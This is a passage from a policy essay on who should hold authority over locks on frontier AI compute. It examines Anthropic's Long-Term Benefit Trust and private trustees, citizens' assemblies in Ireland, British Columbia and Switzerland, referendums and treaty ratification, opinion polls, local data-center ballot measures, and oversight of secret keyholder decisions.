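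The trustees can lose their majority on the board by leaving a seat unfilled, without anybody having to overrule them. In early October, a writer who posts as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, so the trust no longer had a majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

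Even with all four seats filled, the trustees wouldn't be the people who authorize the use of Anthropic's compute. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the company's filing rules out any authority for them over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article from before the filing, described the trust as able to block major decisions. In Anthropic's corporate charter, loops found only a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then stop such a step through their directors, if those directors agreed. It is unclear whether a dangerous model must go to the board before release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker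 that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for that.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Trustees can agree on changes with the board or stockholders, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

For years outsiders couldn't tell how strong this protection was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, argued that Anthropic had never shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. A later edit reported, somewhat reassuringly, that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so wouldn't count toward a supermajority. The agreement that governs the trust was still private in October 2026.

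In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against the people who run the company. It would probably have failed in a crisis like OpenAI's, when the chief executive and nearly all the staff were on the same side.

Enforcement has a similar weakness, because Anthropic's trust exists to protect the public's interests but gives the public no right to enforce it in court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explained that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders have that right. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so an elected attorney general can take it to court.

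### Could private trustees hold keys?

Defenders of private trustees point first to their expertise and independence. Bernanke knows how an independent institution handles a crisis, and Stubbs advises the government on defense science. Neither has to win an election or gains if Anthropic's share price rises. A trustee can therefore oppose a profitable model or a popular government's surveillance program with little to lose personally.

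The objection is that a few people who chose one another would decide for everyone. When Bernanke ran the Fed, two elected presidents had nominated him, the Senate had confirmed him twice, and he testified to Congress regularly. At Anthropic, the other trustees chose him, so he has almost none of the public mandate he had at the Fed, though he is no less expert.

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust compared it to a nonprofit hospital, whose directors often choose their own successors, as the trustees do. But a hospital's mistakes mostly harm its own patients, and it works under licenses and safety laws that elected officials can change. When members choose their successors, a body's expertise can also shift without anyone outside having a say. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks suited to good corporate governance rather than to AI safety.

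The objection is weaker when trustees refuse something. A company needs no public mandate to keep its own model off the market or to turn down a government contract, so its trustees don't either. They need much more authority to approve a training run that could endanger the public, and even more to lock another company's chips.

Private trustees could therefore more easily justify a role in which their approval is required but public officials must also sign. If the officials act as a bloc and approve 10% of illegitimate requests, and the trustees independently approve 10%, only 1% would get both signatures. But if each side also wrongly refuses 10% of proper requests, 19% of those would fail, and the trustees would be blocking some public programs that voters wanted. A legislature could limit this by keeping the power to override the trustees after a delay.

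The 1% figure also depends on the trustees being independent of the government. If they feared another order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June, they might sign to protect the company. Trustees of a company that hoped to sell AI to the government would have a reason to approve the sale. Keys would be safer with people who had no tie to any AI company, but someone outside the companies would have to choose them. A state attorney general could nominate them and a legislature could confirm them. They would serve fixed terms under a published agreement that the attorney general could enforce in court. The keyholders would be private citizens authorized by elected officials.

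## Referendums, treaty ratification and citizens' assemblies

Elected officials could create a compute authority and choose its keyholders without asking the public whether it wants one. Asking first would give the keyholders more input legitimacy. Voters can approve a scheme in a referendum, or their legislators can approve one by ratifying a treaty. A government can also convene a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people selected by lot to study an issue and recommend what to do.

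### Ireland's two assemblies

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life, which made nearly all abortions illegal. Politicians avoided the subject for years because it divided their parties. In 2016 the government referred the issue to a citizens' assembly. A polling company went door to door to recruit 99 members who roughly matched the population in sex, age, region and social class, and a Supreme Court judge chaired the meetings.

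Members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women with personal experience, then discussed the evidence in small groups with facilitators. In April 2017 they voted by secret ballot. Of those voting, 87% opposed keeping the constitutional clause in full, and 64% thought a woman should be able to have an abortion without giving a reason, though most of that 64% wanted a time limit.

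A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and the government outlined the law it would introduce if voters agreed. On May 25, 2018, 66.4% of voters backed repeal. The assembly probably did more to persuade politicians that they could win a vote than to change voters' minds, since polls already showed support for reform.

A later assembly, on gender equality, recommended in 2021 that Ireland replace a constitutional clause about women's duties in the home. Members wanted the new text to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government offered voters a weaker promise, that the state would "strive to support" care within families. A second amendment would have extended the constitution's protection of families to those based on "durable relationships," a term the government struggled to define.

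Nearly all of Ireland's large parties supported the family and care amendments. On March 8, 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. The care amendment's defeat was the heaviest in any Irish referendum.

Some voters opposed the changes on principle and others thought they did too little for carers and disabled people, so the result isn't a clear verdict on the assembly. But its members had never approved the wording on the ballot. A government could likewise ask an assembly whether AI chips should have a lock, then add a clause letting ministers choose the keyholders. The assembly should meet again to vote on the final text, and voters should hear the result before they decide.

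### Volunteers and luck

Random selection gives many people the same chance of an invitation, but most decline. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for an assembly that a Swiss university held in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 (2.5% of those invited) were willing to give up four days, and 40 took part.

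About 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 6.8% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11.2%. The organizers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to correct for these differences, which brought the final group to 37.5% university-educated and 8.1% on the right. They couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as how much free time people had.

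The Irish assembly showed that random selection also needs checking. In early 2018 the polling company discovered that one recruiter had found seven replacement members through acquaintances. They had joined after the assembly finished its work on abortion, so they didn't affect that work.

A small assembly's majority can also differ from the public's by chance. If 45% of the public would favor a compute lock after studying the subject, a perfectly random group of 40 would still produce a majority in favor about 21% of the time. The chance is about 16% for a group of 99 and below 0.1% for a thousand, the size Dahl proposed. Requiring a two-thirds vote in a 99-member assembly would almost eliminate this risk, but would make it harder for the assembly to recommend anything.

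### British Columbia's 60% rule

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly whether to change how it elects its legislature. The assembly had one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members. After almost a year of study and public hearings, the members voted 146–7 for a system in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several of them. The proposal went straight to a referendum, so politicians couldn't rewrite it, as Irish politicians later did with an assembly's proposals.

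But the government had required 60% of the vote and majorities in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 the proposal won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. The governing party had won 77 of 79 seats in 2001 with almost the same share of the vote. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39%.

A 60% rule stops a narrow majority from making a big change that the next narrow majority reverses. It also favors whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. If 57.7% of voters backed a compute lock in a referendum, the proposal would fail, and companies and governments would go on using their chips without one.

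The political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed British Columbia's voters and found that those who knew about the citizens' assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Many of them didn't understand the proposed voting system very well but trusted a group of ordinary people who had taken the time to study it. Many other voters had barely heard of the assembly, so this trust couldn't influence them. An assembly on AI compute would need heavy publicity to influence the wider public.

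Holding an assembly can also backfire. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere reported in 2023 that, in a survey experiment, an assembly could raise people's support for the political system when politicians followed its advice and lower it when they didn't. A government that has already decided who will authorize the use of frontier AI compute would do better not to convene one.

### Austria's finished nuclear plant

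Austria finished its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, in the late 1970s. Protests were growing and the parties disagreed, so Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum that he expected to win. On November 5, 1978, about 50.5% voted against opening the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of some 3.2 million. The plant never produced electricity, and parliament soon banned nuclear power.

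Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost the vote, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the reactor. He lost but stayed in office, and his party won a bigger majority the next year. If a president staked their career on a referendum on a compute lock, voters might likewise use it to judge the president.

Still, the government accepted a very narrow defeat on a plant it had already paid for, and Austria has never gone back to nuclear power. That is good evidence that a referendum can settle an argument over a dangerous technology. A vote before construction could have saved a lot of money. Compute has a similar problem, because companies that had already built data centers without a lock would have a strong argument against paying to replace the chips.

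The vote also had no effect outside Austria, and Czechoslovakia started building a nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border, in the 1980s. A single country's referendum on frontier AI would likewise leave its people exposed to models from elsewhere, which is the main reason to consider a treaty.

### The test ban treaty

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, have all ratified it. Any one of those countries can therefore block it.

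The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In October 1999 the Senate's Republican leaders scheduled a vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at about two weeks' notice. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. When it became clear that the treaty would lose, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but the leaders went ahead. The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, with 48 senators in favor, 51 against and one voting "present."

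Polls at the time found large majorities of Americans in favor of a test ban, so the Senate's decision on a treaty can differ greatly from public opinion. In principle, the 34 senators from the 17 least populous states, which had about 7% of the population at the 2020 census, could block any treaty. One benefit of the two-thirds rule is that a treaty usually needs support from both parties, so it is less likely to become one party's project.

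Presidents often avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by making an executive agreement instead. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. In 2019 the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared thousands of American agreements and found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Presidents may choose treaties for promises they expect to keep, so the legal form may not explain the whole difference. But foreign governments would have reason to doubt a shared compute lock that the next president could abandon on the first day in office.

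A middle option is for both chambers of Congress to approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. This is easier than winning two-thirds of the Senate, and it involves the House, whose seats are allocated by population.

After *Slaughter*, none of these routes would protect a federal keyholder from dismissal, because even a treaty can't override the Constitution. A constitutional amendment could provide that protection, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 states. If it ever passed, it would give the keyholders a strong mandate.

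### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
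- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with the technology kept away from bad actors.

Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public." But the announcement doesn't specify whether the compact would be a treaty or a political declaration, and it doesn't mention a vote by any legislature or electorate. The G20 normally issues declarations that aren't legally binding. If the compact is one of these, the US Senate won't have to consider it, and any government could stop following it after an election.

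Britain might ratify even a binding treaty without a vote in Parliament. The government usually has to wait 21 sitting days after presenting a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it. The House of Commons can postpone ratification repeatedly, but the law doesn't require members to vote.

This would be acceptable for a statement of principles, but it wouldn't be enough if the compact later gave an international body the power to stop compute. The independent experts in the third part come closest to having that power, and for now they would only check developers' work. If their role were to expand from checking to authorizing, the decision should go back to national legislatures, because the public would be accepting a different kind of authority.

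### What polls say about who should control AI

Most Americans want AI to be controlled. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, covered in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

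It is much less clear whom people would trust with that control. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

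"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who picked an option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% of the full sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten. The result suggests that many Americans would accept several parties sharing control, which a threshold rule provides. However, the question was about running AI systems, and someone might trust a partnership to run them but want a different body to approve the compute.

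Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI." International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the top three choices, and AI companies came fourth. That ranking favors experts, but the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and respondents had just read a long list of the technology's possible benefits and dangers. Those who knew least about AI's current abilities were the most likely to choose the companies.

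A third group of respondents seemed to trust companies more. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, summarizes a survey of 1,976 adults taken in February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its limits on military use. The survey's findings can be reconciled with the other results, because people can want a company to be free to refuse a dangerous military request without wanting it to make the rules for everyone else.

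The Swiss organizers asked, "Who should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts?" The national government came first with 31%, and 27% said they didn't know. Independent bodies such as expert committees got 17%, and technology companies 6%. The same people trusted universities more than the government to develop and use AI responsibly, by 57% to 42%, so people can evidently trust experts' competence without wanting them in charge.

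Question design can change these numbers a lot. To limit this, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them and asked some questions in several ways. Half of the voters it surveyed would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. That is mild support for letting state officials hold some keys. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls can give only a broad indication of what people would think of particular proposals. None of these surveys asked about keyholders who could be fired, what should happen after a tie, or whether votes should be secret.

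### Local votes on data centers

Americans voted on AI infrastructure on November 3, 2026. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local measures, and voters favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

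These results are striking, but they don't show what voters think nationally. By a count of the places Bonatesta lists, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine were not binding. Opponents probably got measures onto the ballot mostly in towns where they expected to win. People also had local reasons to object, such as noise, water use and electricity bills, so a town's vote against a data center doesn't show who its voters think should control one built elsewhere.

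Two of the measures gave local voters a role in authorizing large data centers. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on any proposed data center that costs more than $450 million. Twenty megawatts could power very roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a twentieth of the largest site that Epoch AI was tracking in mid-2025. Grove City's voters would therefore vote on any frontier data center proposed there.

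Voters who approve a data center have no say over its later use. The company could train a dangerous model there or rent the chips to a government that wants to watch journalists. A town could demand a say by making a chip lock a condition of its approval, and companies short of sites might accept.

### Assemblies on AI

The Swiss assembly is a useful test of whether ordinary people can deal with AI in a few days. The 40 members spent the first day learning about the technology, and by the end of the fourth they had agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, long-term public funding for research and new legislation on responsible use. The members also wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. These goals are sensible but quite general, and nobody had to act on them because a university rather than the government had convened the assembly.

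Ireland, the best-known user of citizens' assemblies, had not held one on AI by November 2026. A parliamentary committee included one in its 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the recommendation in June. In November, the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, was still proposing one, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar call for a permanent assembly.

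The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a more ambitious plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would start with a worldwide consultation through AI companies' own chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. Participants would then improve the draft in online discussions. Finally, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

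Companies have already run smaller exercises of this kind. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and Anthropic gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. Each company decided what to do with the results. Landemore accepts that a company-run consultation would have limited legitimacy and that AI models might distort what people told them. That problem would be especially serious if people were consulted on who should be able to switch off the company's chips. A public body could use the same technology, but should control the questions and publish the answers.

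Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, also argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global assembly could help rival companies and countries slow down together. Each might be willing to slow down if it trusted the others. Evaluators hired by the companies can't create that trust, but an assembly independent of both companies and governments might. The assembly still couldn't enforce its conclusions, and the American and Chinese governments could ignore it.

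### Can a public vote justify later secret decisions?

Suppose 60% of voters approve a compute lock, and three years later the keyholders secretly allow AI agents to monitor thousands of people. Voters would not have consented to the monitoring, even if the keyholders said the vote authorized them to decide such things, because people can't consent to a use of power they had no reason to expect.

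American surveillance law provides a close parallel. In 2010 and 2011, Congress renewed the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, while the interpretation that allowed the program was still secret. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee didn't give other House members a document describing the program. The government later argued that by renewing the law, Congress had approved the program. An appeals court rejected this argument when it ruled against the program in 2015, because many members of Congress and the entire public hadn't known the program existed.

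Voters can still approve some secrecy, though. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that secrecy can be justified if citizens can openly debate the reasons for it. Most people accept that the police don't announce a search in advance, because the rules for getting a warrant are public and somebody can later check whether the police followed them. By the same logic, a referendum could authorize keyholders to hide the name of a foreign spy whom AI agents were tracking, but not to adopt a secret rule about whom the agents may track.

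Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that one citizens' assembly set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and a later one judge whether officials respected those limits. Neither assembly would diagnose technical failures or choose the response, because those jobs need speed and expertise. For compute, an assembly might decide that keyholders may never approve compiling files on journalists, or that they may approve emergency cyberdefense for two days. The keyholders would apply those rules to each request.

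A larger group is more likely to leak the secret decisions it reviews. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% for 99 members and 11% for twelve. A smaller jury of citizens with security clearances could therefore examine a random sample of requests. Federal grand juries of 16 to 23 ordinary citizens already hear evidence in secret before deciding whether to bring criminal charges. A jury of twelve would represent the public less well than an assembly, but checking whether officials followed a rule doesn't require a perfectly representative group.

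### Renewal, recall and scheduled re-votes

Voters who approve a compute lock would be guessing how it will work, and a second vote would let them use what they had learned. In 1990, 54.5% of Swiss voters backed a ten-year ban on new nuclear plants. The ban ended in 2000, and 58.4% voted against extending it in 2003. In 2017, after the Fukushima disaster, 58.2% approved an energy law that banned new plants again. The policy changed several times, but later majorities could correct earlier ones without a constitutional crisis.

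A second vote looks less fair when a government calls it because it disliked the first result. In 1992, 50.7% of Danish voters rejected the European Union's Maastricht Treaty, and in 1993 a majority accepted it after their government negotiated exemptions. Some opponents thought the government would have kept asking until it got a yes. Setting the date of the next vote in the original law avoids this suspicion and stops a government from choosing a moment when fear of an attack would help it.

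The law also needs a default outcome in case nobody renews the scheme. If the locks on the chips open, companies or officials who want unrestricted compute could get it by blocking the vote. If the chips stop working, a small group could threaten to shut down much of the economy. It would be safer for the existing rules to continue until voters reject them, and then for another year or so while the legislature writes a replacement.

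An expiry date works better for individual approvals, and for special powers such as the surveillance authority that Senate Democrats let lapse in June, than for the scheme as a whole. The government loses something if it can't persuade anyone to renew an approval or a power, but if the whole scheme expired, the public would lose its protection.

Countries can lose bargaining power when they make a treaty permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more stable, but countries without nuclear weapons lost their best opportunity to demand disarmament in return for renewal. Smaller countries that joined a compute treaty would be in the same position, so they should be wary of giving up periodic renewal too soon.

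Recall lets voters remove an official before a term ends, usually after enough of them sign a petition. It would work poorly for keyholders who vote in secret, because voters wouldn't know whom to remove. If the votes were public, a majority could recall a keyholder for refusing something popular but illegal. In 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state's ban on same-sex marriage. The next year, three of its seven justices faced a routine vote on whether to keep their seats, and voters removed all three.

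Officials may also change their behavior before such a vote. In 2004 Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found that Pennsylvania's trial judges gave longer sentences as their retention votes approached. Keyholders might likewise approve a popular surveillance program a few months before facing voters. A recall would take months of petitioning and campaigning, so it is less dangerous than letting a president fire keyholders overnight. But it still lets an angry majority punish keyholders for the refusals that the lock exists to protect.

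A scheduled re-vote on whether to keep the lock puts less pressure on each keyholder than electing the keyholders would. Voters also need enough information to decide. If the government published secret requests after eight years and held a re-vote every ten, voters at the first re-vote could read only the requests from the first two years. A citizen jury could check a sample from the other eight years and report, before the vote, how often the keyholders had broken the rules the public approved.
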